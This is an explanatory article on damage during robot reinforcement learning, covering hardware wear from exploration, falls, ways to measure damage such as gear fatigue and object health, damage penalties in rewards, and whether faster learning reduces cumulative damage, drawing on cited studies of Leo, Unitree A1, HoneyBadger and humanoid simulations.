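# Safety while robots learn: damage, learning speed, constraints and responsibility

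## How robots learn by trial and error, and why it can break them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour to raise later scores. It doesn't require anyone to specify the correct movements in advance or to have an exact model of the machine. Roboticists have used it on physical robots since the 1990s. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (Fabisch, Petzoldt and colleagues, 2019) describes a six-legged machine that learned in 1997 to lift and swing its legs, then to walk, and finally to walk towards a light. Much of the later research used video games and simulated bodies, where mistakes do no physical damage, but a physical robot's mistakes can break its motors, gears or frame.

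### A four-legged robot learns to walk

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), at Berkeley, report in *A Walk in the Park* that a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, learned to walk on dense foam tiles in about 20 minutes in each of four runs. It took about as long on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. The team had tuned the settings in simulation beforehand, but the robot learned to walk from scratch.

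Twenty times a second, the A1's software reads the *state*: the tilt of the body, how fast it is turning and moving, the angle and speed of every joint, which feet touch the ground, and the previous command. It then picks an *action*, which here means a target angle for each of the 12 joints. The *policy* is the rule that turns the state into the action, in this case a neural network. A simple controller underneath turns each target into a torque:

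$$\tau = K_p(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q^*$ is the joint's target angle, $q$ is its current angle, $\dot{q}$ is its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. The motor pushes harder the further the joint is from its target. The second term damps the motion.

After each action the learner receives a *reward*, a single number. Smith and colleagues gave 1 point when the robot moved forward at between one and two times a target speed, and less outside that band. They also subtracted a penalty for turning. The learner tries to maximise the expected sum of all future rewards,

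$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

This reward does not measure damage. A fall lowers the total only by cutting off the rewards that would have followed, and a badly written reward can even favour falling. In early trials the team measured forward speed along the robot's own body axis, and the A1 started diving onto its head, because when its body pitched nose-down, the speed of the fall counted as forward speed. The team fixed this by measuring speed along the ground instead.

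An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting position to some ending condition. The A1's episodes ended only when its body rolled or pitched more than 30 degrees. A separate policy, trained earlier, then got the robot back on its feet. This return to a starting position is called a *reset*. When the robot was about to wander out of the training area, a person picked it up and turned it round.

The learning happened on a laptop, in the twentieth of a second between actions. In that time, the laptop updated a *critic* 20 times and then the policy once. The critic is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state, and the policy update moved the policy towards actions with high estimates. The laptop stored old experience, so it could use the same stumble in many updates.

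At first the A1 mostly shuffled backwards. After five minutes it inched forward unsteadily. After ten it took fairly large steps but could not keep its balance. After fifteen it had settled into a more cautious gait that kept it upright.

### Exploration, and what it does to a machine

Before any of those updates, the A1 spent about a minute, or 1,000 actions, moving its joints to random targets. This is the crudest form of *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known. Milder exploration continues through the rest of training because the policy keeps some randomness in its choices.

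A learner without a model of its own body can find out what an action does only by trying it. If it always repeats whatever has looked best so far, it collects no evidence that something else is better. It also learns from failures, and Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) point out that a critic needs both good and bad attempts to rank one action above another. Their paper, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is a review of their own experience at Google, Stanford and Berkeley.

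In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) tested how much a learner loses without deliberate exploration. They removed the random noise from a standard algorithm on four simulated walking tasks. Scores dropped by roughly 14, 23 and 32 per cent on three tasks and hardly changed on the fourth. The simulated robots still learned something, which Raffin and colleagues attributed to a reward that guided them as they went. Many practical tasks offer no such guidance. If a robot is rewarded only for holding an object, it has no reward to learn from until it first grasps one.

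The usual way to explore also strains the hardware. Most algorithms add a random number to every command at every step, independent of the one before. In the torque equation above, this makes $q^*$ jump many times a second, and the torque jumps with it, often reversing direction. In a geared joint, each reversal also crosses the backlash, the small gap between meshing teeth, so the teeth separate and strike each other again. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, identify the resulting gearbox fatigue as one of two sources of damage in Leo, a two-legged walking robot. Much of the shaking yields no information, because a heavy limb responds too slowly to follow it and successive pushes cancel out.

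Raffin and colleagues trained a controller for a humanoid robot's neck, which bends under the pull of four tendons. They began with the usual method of adding new random noise to the commands at each step, but had to stop early because the rapid commands were rubbing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them. They then made the noise a function of the robot's state and drew a new random function only after a set number of steps, so that similar positions received similar noise and the motion stayed smooth. With this change, the neck trained for two hours, and the learned controller was as precise as an existing hand-designed one.

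However, smoothing can slow learning, as it did when Smith and colleagues passed the simulated A1's commands through a smoothing filter. They attribute this to the filter making the effect of a command depend on earlier commands, which the state does not fully record.

Falls are the other hazard. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained the Minitaur, a small quadruped whose eight motors drive its legs without gearboxes. Training took about two hours and 400 episodes of at most ten seconds each, with a person resetting the robot by hand. The team smoothed the actions during the first 50 episodes and kept the gains low so that an extreme target would produce only a modest torque. They still warn that falls quickly damage the hardware, and they call the lack of a safety layer a main obstacle to trying the method on larger robots.

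### Three places to make the mistakes

The A1 and the Minitaur both learned *from scratch on hardware*. Training on the real robot avoids the errors of simulated physics, but the robot has to carry out every random command and take every fall from the first minute onward.

The second approach is to train a policy in simulation and then transfer it to a real robot, so the flailing and falling of early exploration happen in software. A simulator can run many copies of a robot at once, far faster than real time, and set each one upright again with a line of code. Smith and colleagues cite another group's A1 policy that needed 1.2 billion steps of practice, about four and a half months of robot time, which a simulator completed in a day.

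A policy trained in simulation carries the simulator's errors over to the physical robot. The difference between simulated and physical behaviour is called the reality gap. Ibarz and colleagues traced it in their legged robots mainly to how the motors respond to commands and to the delay between sensing and acting. Modelling both more accurately let them transfer walking gaits with no training on the physical robot. Another remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary friction, masses and other properties between simulated copies, so that the policy has to work across the whole range and will, they hope, work on the real robot too.

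A good score in simulation is weak evidence that a policy will work well on a physical robot. *What Matters for Sim-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies for a Unitree Go1 quadruped, one trained on 128 randomised copies in simulation and the other on 8,192. The two did about equally well in simulation, but on the physical robot the policy trained on 128 copies was less stable and earned much less reward.

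Contact is harder to simulate than free movement, and even harder when the policy works from camera images. In the same study, a policy trained in simulation for a Franka Panda arm could find and reach a cube but often failed to grasp and lift it. As and colleagues mainly blame the contact between gripper and cube, which their simulator did not capture, and differences between rendered and real images.

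A robot's motors still heat up with the current they draw, even if its policy was trained in a simulator. Its parts also wear, and a policy that no longer learns cannot adjust to the change. Ibarz and colleagues report that a walking policy can stop working within a few weeks because the robot has changed, and that one grasping policy lost 5 per cent of its performance in as few as 800 grasps as the fingers degraded.

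In the third approach, the robot starts from a policy learned in simulation or from human demonstrations and continues learning on hardware. Demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task while software records the sensor readings and movements. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that a network can then learn to predict the operator's next movement, a method called behavioural cloning. The recordings suit the robot's abilities because they come from the robot itself. However, they are expensive, and making them is risky because operators sometimes forget that they are controlling a machine and move in a way that it can't handle.

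Starting with a competent policy spares the robot most of the random flailing, but it does not guarantee steady improvement. A study by As and colleagues describes a "downward spiral" in which a critic trained on the simulator's physics overrates some actions in situations the real robot meets. Updates then push the policy towards those actions, which lead to even less familiar situations, and the robot can end up worse than it was before it began learning on hardware. With one standard way of updating the networks, all three physical robots in the study failed to improve. Changing the policy more slowly, with one small update for every 20 updates to the critic, fixed this. Keeping data from earlier training also helped.

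So even a robot that can do its job when it arrives can later do it badly for a while. It will probably fail less often and less severely than a beginner, but the failures happen on the physical machine, perhaps while it is holding something.

### Learning on robots in 2025 and 2026

Most training of walking robots now takes place in simulation. Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin, in a webinar transcribed on the same page as Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, says that training in simulation and transferring the result directly to the robot is a standardised recipe that works on any four-legged robot. He is less satisfied with the results on humanoids, which often take small, stuttering steps to stay upright, and says engineers increasingly use recorded human motion to guide their training. Simulators are more accurate for walking than for handling objects, according to As and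 colleagues, who also describe learning online, on the robot as data arrives, as "far from being the standard practice" in robotics generally.

Their own study shows that it is useful for improving policies trained in simulation. They improved such policies in more than 100 physical training runs on the Panda arm, the Go1 quadruped and a remote-controlled race car. The arm went from frequent failed grasps to almost perfect success in roughly ten minutes, including time for resets. The Go1 result deserves more caution, because the researchers had deliberately restricted the range of speeds in its simulated training to leave it something to learn. People still reset the robots between episodes and intervened for safety.

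Companies have begun to report similar work outside the laboratory. Humanoid, a robot maker, says in an undated announcement of its KinetIQ Ascend method that it starts from human demonstrations and then applies reinforcement learning on its production robots. It reports that throughput rose by 42 per cent when robots moved steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor, and that the success rate for lifting a tote with both arms rose from 78 to 99 per cent after a few days of learning. These figures measure output and reliability, not wear or breakage. The company also wants robots to keep learning on customers' premises after delivery, using each correction by a supervisor as new training data.

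Under that plan, robots would make some of their learning mistakes in places where other people work rather than on a padded laboratory floor, which makes four practical questions more pressing. Does a robot that learns faster do less damage, or just the same damage in less time? Who sets the limits it must stay within while it learns, such as the A1's 30-degree tilt and the tendon robot's range of permitted forces? Who supplies the padding, supervises the training and pays for worn parts? And who is responsible if a robot that is still learning injures someone or breaks their property?

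## What counts as damage, and how it is measured

A robot can wear out its own parts, break one in an accident, damage the things around it or injure a person. Engineers have to count this damage to compare how much of it two ways of learning cause. A single count can't cover all four kinds, because a change that reduces one kind can increase another.

*Fatigue* is the gradual weakening of a part under repeated load. No single load does visible harm, but eventually the part cracks under a load that it has carried many times before. *Breakage in one event* happens when a single load exceeds the part's strength, as in a hard fall. Koryakovskiy (2018), in *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics*, warns that exploration raises the risk of both, because unusual movements speed up wear and, outside a controlled setting, can easily end in catastrophic failure. A gear weakened by fatigue may also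 break in a fall that a new gear would survive.

*Damage to objects* often leaves the robot unharmed, as when an arm crushes an egg or knocks a glass off a shelf. *Injury to people* needs a separate count, because an injured hand can't be replaced like a gear. None of the experiments described below measured injury, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a learning robot would hurt someone.

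### Damage during learning and damage afterwards

*Cumulative damage* is all the damage done from the start of learning until the robot performs as well as required. The *damage rate* is the damage done per hour of operation. A high rate may be tolerable for an afternoon of learning but not for a finished policy, which may run for years.

Leo, a two-legged walking robot at Delft University of Technology, failed at very different rates depending on whether and how it was learning. A boom keeps it from falling sideways, foam pads cushion its falls, and elastic elements protect its hip and knee gears from shocks. Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, reports that the physical Leo could walk for more than eight hours without a failure under a pre-programmed controller. When it learned by trying to improve an existing gait, something broke about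 every half hour. When it learned from scratch, it failed after five minutes on average.

Meijdam gives three reasons for this. Walking loads the parts, for example each time a foot hits the floor. The robot also has to fall before it can learn to avoid falling, and in an earlier Delft experiment it took about 5,000 falls to produce a stable gait. Finally, random exploration shakes the joints. He thought only the shaking could be removed without harming the learning, so he looked for gentler ways to explore.

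### The Delft study of Leo

Koryakovskiy and colleagues continued that work in 2017 by comparing nine exploration rules. They ran everything in simulation because tests on the real Leo would have kept damaging it.

Their model of fatigue concerns the last gear in Leo's motors, an anodised aluminium gear with 45 teeth. The model treats each reversal of the torque, which makes the teeth strike each other, as one cycle of stress. Engineers know from tests of materials roughly how many cycles of a given size a metal can survive. If $N_k$ is that number for the $k$-th reversal and $K$ is the number of reversals during learning, the fatigue of the gear is

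$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{45\,N_k}$$

If a tooth could survive 1,000 reversals of a given size, each one uses up a thousandth of that tooth's life. The model assumes that all 45 teeth share the load equally, so each reversal uses up 1/45,000 of the gear's life. The gear fails when $J$, the sum of these fractions, reaches 1. The simulation continues past that point, so a final $J$ of 79 means that the robot would have worn out about 79 gears.

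The focus on reversals is based on an inference. Meijdam compared Leo's eight hours of pre-programmed walking with its five minutes of random movement. Apart from falls, which the foam cushioned, the main difference he saw was the number of reversals, so he assumed that reversals caused most of the damage. He also found that a real motor of Leo's type lasted longer when he limited how fast its commands could change, which gives the assumption some physical support.

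Thirty times a second, the simulated Leo chose one of seven voltages, from −10.7 to +10.7 volts, for each of three motors. The learning algorithm, called SARSA, kept an estimate of the future reward for each choice in each state. The five most instructive exploration rules used those estimates as follows:

- Greedy always takes the action with the highest estimate.
- ε-greedy does the same 95 per cent of the time and otherwise picks any action at random.
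- PADA, short for "previous action-dependent action", may only keep each voltage where it was or move it one level up or down. Within those limits it takes the best action 95 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise.
- OU, named after the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, adds noise to the best action at every step. The noise drifts gradually instead of jumping.
- OU-PADA applies PADA's limits when it chooses the best action and then adds the drifting noise.

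Koryakovskiy and colleagues ran each rule 50 times, with each run lasting about 30,000 simulated seconds (a little over eight hours). The table gives the averages with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The return is the total reward, and a higher return means faster and more energy-efficient walking.

| Exploration rule | Fatigue $J$ (gears worn out) | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68.7 ± 34.0 | 1,984 ± 241 | 1,908 ± 193 |
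| ε-greedy | 79.1 ± 21.2 | 3,529 ± 351 | 2,109 ± 122 |
| PADA | 1.9 ± 1.1 | 5,099 ± 399 | 1,824 ± 180 |
| OU | 58.3 ± 2.3 | 15,919 ± 144 | 3,501 ± 110 |
| OU-PADA | 2.9 ± 2.7 | 12,435 ± 227 | 2,811 ± 174 |

Compared with ε-greedy, PADA cut the number of worn-out gears from 79.1 to 1.9 but raised the number of falls from 3,529 to 5,099. It also raised the predicted time to the first worn-out gear from 4.4 minutes to 339, although that second figure is very uncertain. (One sentence in the paper has PADA reducing the time to failure, and another puts OU-PADA's falls close to Greedy's. The paper's own results contradict both.)

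PADA allows only small changes of voltage at each step, so a motor needs six steps, or a fifth of a second, to go from full voltage in one direction to full voltage in the other. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that this limit both protects the gears and causes falls. Small changes of voltage rarely reverse the torque, so the gear teeth seldom strike each other. But a robot that has begun to topple may need to throw a leg forward immediately, which can take a sudden reversal of torque.

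They offer this as a hypothesis, and a variant called PADA-2 supports it. PADA-2 lets the voltage change by up to two levels at a time. Falls dropped to 2,962, while fatigue rose only to 4.9 gears. PADA-2 caused fewer falls and less fatigue than ε-greedy, with a slightly lower return. So gentle exploration does not have to cause more falls than ordinary random exploration, although none of the nine rules had both the lowest fatigue and the fewest falls.

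Choosing between PADA and ε-greedy takes a price for each kind of damage. If a replacement gearbox costs $p_g$ and an average fall costs $p_f$, the total cost of learning is

$$C = p_g J + p_f F$$

where $F$ is the number of falls. Take an invented price of €50 per gearbox and another of €1 per fall. ε-greedy then costs €3,955 for gearboxes and €3,529 for falls, or €7,484 in all. PADA costs €95 and €5,099, or €5,194. If a fall costs €5 instead, ε-greedy comes to €21,600 and PADA to €25,590, so the order reverses. The two cost the same when a fall costs about €2.46, roughly a twentieth of the price of a gearbox.

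Koryakovskiy and colleagues don't put a figure on the harm from falls relative to gear damage, but their advice depends on which matters more for a given robot. They recommend PADA, PADA-2 or OU-PADA for robots like Leo, which can withstand falls but have fragile gears. Where falls do the most harm, they recommend Greedy or one of three rules that explore only occasionally and more gently than ε-greedy. For a robot with hardened steel gears that suffers little from crashes, they favour OU or OU-PADA because these produce better walking. They suggest that reducing both kinds of damage at once would require a faster learning algorithm.

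The exploration rule used during learning also affected the finished policy. With random exploration switched off, the policy learned with ε-greedy would still have worn out a gear about every 12 minutes. The figure was 54 minutes for OU and nearly 12 hours for PADA, again with wide uncertainty. So a robot can finish learning and still destroy its gearboxes quickly if nothing in its training discouraged that.

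### What the common measures miss

A count of falls doesn't record how fast the robot was moving, which part hit the ground or whether there was foam underneath. It also misses damage done while the robot is upright. The Greedy rule had the fewest falls of the nine but still wore out an estimated 69 gears.

Counting torque reversals captures some of that hidden wear, but not how hard the teeth strike. In tests on a physical pendulum, Meijdam lengthened the predicted life of the gears with PADA, which reduced the number of reversals, and with a filter that smoothed the commands, which reduced the damage from each reversal. A count would have missed most of the filter's benefit. The fatigue sum $J$ does better because it weights each reversal by its size, but it still leaves out shocks from the ground. After learning with OU, the simulated Leo lifted its legs high and took large steps. Its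 swinging foot was moving at about 0.87 metres per second just before it landed, compared with 0.66 after ε-greedy. Koryakovskiy and colleagues presume that these steps do more damage, but $J$ does not include this extra damage. They measured these speeds in only five runs per rule, and the spreads overlap.

The time to first failure is easy to understand, and on a physical robot it includes every cause of failure, but it covers only the beginning of learning. ε-greedy and OU would have worn out their first gear after 4.4 and 5.2 minutes, which makes them look almost equally destructive, yet the wear from their finished policies differed by a factor of more than four. For several rules, wear slowed after about 25 minutes, so a forecast based on the first five minutes would have been too high.

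The number of parts replaced is the closest of these measures to a repair bill, but it misses wear that has not yet made a part fail. A robot that has used up 5 per cent of its gears' life and one that has used up 95 per cent may both have needed no new gears. The number also depends on whether technicians replace parts on a schedule or wait for them to break.

A *constraint violation* is any moment when the robot crosses a limit set in advance, such as a maximum force or a minimum distance from an obstacle. Counting violations is common in research on safe learning because software can do it automatically in any task. But the count usually doesn't distinguish a slight overshoot from a severe one, and it is misleading if the limits are badly chosen. A robot can also wear out its gears through thousands of permitted reversals without crossing any limit. In *OOPSIEVERSE*, Balaji, Bahety and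 colleagues (2026) criticise existing safe-learning benchmarks for relying on such task-specific limits and abstract costs instead of modelling physical damage.

Engineers can also measure how much function a robot has lost. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) assigns each joint a health value from 0 to 1, where 1 means the motor has full control of the joint and a value near 0 means it has almost none. The learner has to estimate these values from recent commands and movements, which no longer match when a joint weakens. This helps a robot adapt to existing damage but gives little warning of fatigue, because a joint would still score 1 if its gear had used up nine tenths of its life but turned normally.

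### Wear as a learning objective

Once engineers can quantify damage, they can include it in the reward. For falls, the obvious step is a larger penalty. *Avoiding failure states during reinforcement learning* (Van Diepen, 2011) considers this for the robot Leo but warns against punishing it too harshly.

Wear is harder to penalise because the robot has no sensor for it. Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, tackled this problem for tools that a robot arm uses to push an object or open a door. After each simulated attempt, software divided the tool into small elements and calculated the stress in each one over time. It then added up the damage with Miner's rule, the standard formula for fatigue under varying loads:

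$$D = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of stress cycles of size $k$ that the element went through, and $N_k$ is the number it could survive. Leo's fatigue sum applies the same rule to a gear. The tool fails when its most damaged element reaches $D = 1$, so it can survive $1/D - 1$ further attempts, where $D$ is the value for that element.

Wu and colleagues rewarded the learner for making its tools last longer, but only when it completed the task. Otherwise it could have earned the reward by barely touching the object. In simulation, tools used for pushing lasted 1.33 to 8.01 times as long as they did with a policy trained only on the task, and the object ended up about as close to its target. For opening a door, the two tools tested lasted 4.61 and 6.49 times as long.

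They also trained a policy to minimise the torque at the end of the arm. Torque is much easier to calculate than stress inside the tool, but it was a poor substitute. The policy performed badly with one of the four tools because the contact point that needed the least torque put the most stress on a weak part of the tool.

The team then transferred the policies to a physical arm and used 3D-printed tools until they broke, running three trials for each combination of tool and policy. In the pushing task, one tool lasted 1,682 attempts on average, compared with 844 under the ordinary policy. The other had survived more than 900 when the researchers stopped, compared with 281 under the ordinary policy. In the door task, the averages rose from 611 attempts to more than 1,900 with one tool and from 522 to 824 with the other. The researchers had cut small notches into the tools to make them fail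 sooner, so these numbers can be used to compare policies but not to predict how long an ordinary tool would last.

These physical gains concern the damage rate of a finished policy, since all the learning took place in simulation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guide learning on a real robot as it stands, because nobody can observe the stress inside a real tool in use.

### Damage to objects

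Balaji and colleagues built OopsieVerse to measure damage in simulated household tasks, such as putting a box on a shelf of bottles or pouring water near a laptop. Ordinary simulators check only whether the robot finished the task, so a robot can smash a wineglass and still get a perfect score. OopsieVerse gives the robot and every object a health value that starts at 100 and falls toward 0 as damage accumulates. It tracks the health of each rigid part separately and uses the lowest value as the health of the whole object.

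For mechanical damage, the software splits the contact forces on a part into those along the direction in which the part is accelerating, $F_\parallel$, and those across it, $F_\perp$. The former stand for sudden impacts and the latter for steady squeezing or pulling. The health lost at each step is

$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the part's sensitivity to the two kinds of force, $E$ is the load it can take unharmed, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage builds up beyond that. The wineglass has $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $E = 15$ and $\Lambda = 100$. With $F_\parallel = 10$ and $F_\perp = 12$, the load is 16, one unit above the limit, and the glass loses all 100 points of health in a single step. Similar formulas cover heat, cold and contact with liquid.

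This model measures damage from overload but not from fatigue. A force below the limit does no damage however often the robot repeats it, so OopsieVerse would miss the slow wear that destroyed Leo's gears. The researchers also set the parameters by hand and describe the model as an approximation. For the robot, they chose $\alpha = 0.01$ and $E = 70$, so an impact would need a force of 7,000 in the simulator's units to do any damage on its own. The scores are therefore much more informative about damage to crockery than about damage to the robot from its own collisions.

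To train safer policies, Balaji and colleagues subtracted the damage from the task reward:

$$r = R_{\text{task}} - w\,(d_{\text{mech}} + d_{\text{therm}} + d_{\text{fluid}})$$

The weight $w$ sets how much task reward the learner will give up to avoid a given amount of damage, much like the penalty per fall in the Leo calculation. An attempt counted as safe if the robot completed the task and every object kept more than 95 points of health.

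In simulation, the penalty raised the rate of safe completion in all three tasks tested. The rate rose from 13 to 33 per cent for shelving a cereal box and from 20 to 100 per cent for moving a cup of water, both with policies that had first learned from human demonstrations. A policy trained from scratch to place a plate on a counter reached more than 80 per cent, compared with almost zero without the penalty. With the task reward alone, the policy learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to bring it closer to the target.

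The learner still had to cause damage before it could learn from the penalty. The plate policy trained for 100,000 steps, and the damage declined only gradually. A broken plate costs nothing in simulation, where the next attempt begins with a new one. The results show that a damage penalty can produce a gentler finished policy, but not that a physical robot could learn this way with an acceptable number of breakages.

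A policy can also succeed at its task and still cause a great deal of damage. The researchers tested GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia, without further training. In simulation, it opened a microwave door in 92 per cent of attempts but did so without damage in only 4 per cent. It turned on a stove in 88 per cent but did so safely in only 8 per cent. The exact rates depend on the hand-set limits, but the usual measure of success would not have recorded this damage.

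Balaji and colleagues also ran a small trial on a physical Franka Panda arm, using policies trained on simulated demonstrations. One policy learned only from demonstrations in which no object's health fell below 95. It behaved unsafely in 3 of 20 attempts at shelving a box or pouring water, for example by toppling a fragile object or spilling water on a laptop. A policy trained on demonstrations from operators who had no damage display behaved unsafely in 15 of 20. The two policies finished the task about equally often. This suggests that the simulated health values are related to safety on a real robot, at least for these two tasks. The trial did not test the penalty, because neither policy had learned from it.

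## Does faster learning mean less damage?

One argument is that faster learning means less damage because the robot spends less time training. A robot that needs ten hours to learn a task may fall over, wear down its gears and knock things off shelves during that time. A better algorithm might teach it the same task in two hours, leaving less time for such damage to occur.

Koryakovskiy and colleagues relied on this argument when they proposed faster learning as the way to reduce Leo's falls and gear fatigue together. They thought that exploration guided by knowledge of the task might make learning faster. Their experiment did not test the idea, because every exploration rule ran for the same simulated time, about eight hours. The totals show how much damage each rule did in that time, not how much it did before Leo walked well enough. The learning curves are a small hint against the argument,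 because PADA and OU-PADA, the two rules that were gentlest on the gears, improved slightly more slowly than the others.

### The hidden premise

Let $T$ be the operating time a robot needs to reach the required performance, and $\bar d$ its average damage rate over that time. Its cumulative damage is

$$D = \bar d\,T$$

Faster learning reduces $T$, but it reduces $D$ only if $\bar d$ does not rise enough to offset the drop in $T$. This is an unstated premise of the argument.

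Here is an example with invented numbers. One method takes 10 hours and makes the robot fall 6 times an hour, which gives 60 falls. Another takes only 2 hours, but the robot falls 40 times an hour, which gives 80. The second method is five times as fast and does a third more damage. In general, method 2 does less damage than method 1 when

$$\frac{\bar d_2}{\bar d_1} < \frac{T_1}{T_2}$$

In the example, the faster method causes as many falls in total as the slower one if the robot falls 30 times an hour. Engineers have to apply the rule to each kind of damage separately, because a method can meet it for falls but not for gear wear.

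In one situation the argument is sound. Suppose that the damage rate depends only on how well the robot currently performs, so that a beginner falls often and a competent walker seldom does. Let $p$ be the level of performance, $d(p)$ the damage rate at that level, and $v(p)$ the speed at which the learner improves there. If it improves steadily from 0 to the required level $p^*$, then

$$D = \int_0^{p^*} \frac{d(p)}{v(p)}\,dp$$

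Doubling $v$ everywhere halves the damage, because the robot goes through the same clumsy stages but spends half as long in each. The reduction is smaller, and damage may even increase, if whatever raises $v$ also raises $d$, as bolder exploration might. The benefit also depends on which stage gets shorter, so a method that speeds up only the final polishing, when the robot hardly ever falls, prevents very little damage.

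"Faster" can mean that the robot needs less experience, that several robots share the work, that the computer performs more updates per step, or that the robot moves more quickly. Each of these changes $T$ and $\bar d$ differently.

### Learning from less experience

*Sample efficiency* is how little physical experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. This kind of speed best supports the argument that faster learning means less damage, because the robot actually spends less time moving.

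On-robot learning times for walking have fallen considerably. In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues taught a Minitaur to walk in about two hours and 160,000 control steps. A follow-up project taught the same type of robot to walk forward and backward in about an hour and a half. *RealAnt* (2020) describes a cheap four-legged robot that learned to stand, turn and walk from ten minutes of experience. DayDreamer, which learns a model of the robot's dynamics and uses it to generate extra practice data, taught a Unitree A1 to walk within an hour. Smith and colleagues then cut the A1's time to 20 minutes.

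Records of damage are much harder to find in this history. Smith and colleagues compare nine walking projects, including their own, in a table that lists the hardware, number of samples and hours of training, but not falls or broken parts. Haarnoja and colleagues mention that they often ran into hardware and communication errors, but readers can't tell from the two-hour training time how many there were or how serious they were.

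Two projects from 2025 report both falls and learning time. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* describes a method that adjusts, during learning, how heavily the reward weighs forward speed against penalties for breaking limits. With this method, a physical 60 kg quadruped reached 0.1 metres per second after about 10 minutes and 0.3 after about 40. It completed five trials without a fall. The robot had to drag along an attached support structure, which the researchers had set up so that it did not help with balance.

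In the other project, *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained the HoneyBadger, a 12 kg quadruped, to walk forward using about eight minutes of data per run.

| Project | Robot | Time to learn | Measures given with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | Minitaur | about 2 hours | time, attempts |
| *RealAnt* | RealAnt | 10 minutes of experience | time, attempts |
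| DayDreamer | Unitree A1 | 1 hour | time, samples (as listed by Smith and colleagues) |
| Smith and colleagues | Unitree A1 | 20 minutes | time, samples |
| *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* | 60 kg quadruped | about 40 minutes | time, falls (none in five trials) |
| Bohlinger and colleagues | HoneyBadger | 8 minutes of data, 17 to 30 minutes in all | time, falls (15 to 39 per run) |

The rows can't show whether quicker learners do less damage, because the robots, tasks and target speeds all differ. The 60 kg robot took twice as long to learn as the A1 but never fell, which may be due as much to its build and slow gait as to the way it learned.

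The HoneyBadger runs allow a closer comparison, since the robot and the learning algorithm stayed the same. Bohlinger and colleagues tried two ways of controlling the legs. In one, the policy set the target angle of each joint directly. In the other, a built-in rhythm moved the feet in a trot and the policy adjusted their paths. The results for walking forward were:

| Place | Control | Falls | Length of session | Top speed afterwards |
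|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | joint targets | 15 | 25 min | 0.85 m/s |
| Office | built-in rhythm | 38 | 30 min | 0.30 m/s |
| Cobblestones outdoors | joint targets | 19 | 19 min | 0.25 m/s |
| Cobblestones outdoors | built-in rhythm | 39 | 17 min | 0.33 m/s |

The shortest session had the most falls, but session length doesn't measure how soon the robot learned to walk, so this isn't evidence against the argument that faster learning means less damage. Every run used the same 20,000 steps, or 500 seconds, of training data. The sessions lasted longer than that because people had to pick the robot up, turn it round and deal with safety stops, and because the times include a test at the end.

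Falls ranged from 1.8 to 4.7 per minute of training data, depending on the control method and the ground. A method that halved the learning time but raised the fall rate by that much would do more damage in total. The table has only one run for each combination, so the exact ratio could easily change if the runs were repeated.

The ranking was also reversed in simulation, where the robot with the built-in rhythm never fell, while the one with joint targets fell several times when trained to run as fast as possible. On the physical robot, the rhythm kept pushing joints close to their limits and triggering the safety stops, which Bohlinger and colleagues say led to many unnecessary falls. Damage rates from simulation can therefore even rank two methods in the wrong order.

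The fewest falls, 6 in a 25-minute session, came from a failed run in which the HoneyBadger was supposed to walk in any direction using joint targets but learned to stand still instead. Because the robot never reached the required performance, the run has no cumulative damage figure to compare.

### A test in simulation

The experiment that comes closest to testing the speed argument took place entirely in simulation. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk forward at half a metre per second. They counted a robot as walking once it stayed up for most of a 12-second episode and averaged at least 0.4 metres per second, in three consecutive blocks of 1,000 steps. Each run used one robot and up to 83 minutes of experience.

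The method speeds up learning in two main ways. The first is mirroring. A humanoid's left and right sides are alike, so the learner can swap the sides of a recorded step and learn from the mirror image as well, which provides more training data without any extra movement. The second is raising the gains of the joint controllers, which makes the joints stiffer and the effect of each command more predictable.

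The table shows the settings in which every run learned to walk. The last column is the average number of falls divided by the average time to walk. This is a fair approximation of the rate of falls during learning, because 99 per cent of the falls in successful runs happened before the robot could walk.

| Setting | Robot | Minutes to walk | Falls | Falls per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both techniques | G1 | 13 | 443 | 34 |
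| No mirroring | G1 | 21 | 646 | 31 |
| Low gains | G1 | 22 | 689 | 31 |
| Both techniques | T1 | 13 | 437 | 34 |
| No mirroring | T1 | 18 | 583 | 32 |
| Low gains | T1 | 66 | 2,567 | 39 |

Learning times vary by a factor of five, but the fall rate stays between 31 and 39 a minute. The unstated assumption that the fall rate is constant roughly holds here, so Bohlinger and Peters can reasonably conclude that "learning faster also means falling less". However, each setting had only two to four runs, and the researchers haven't yet tried the method on physical robots.

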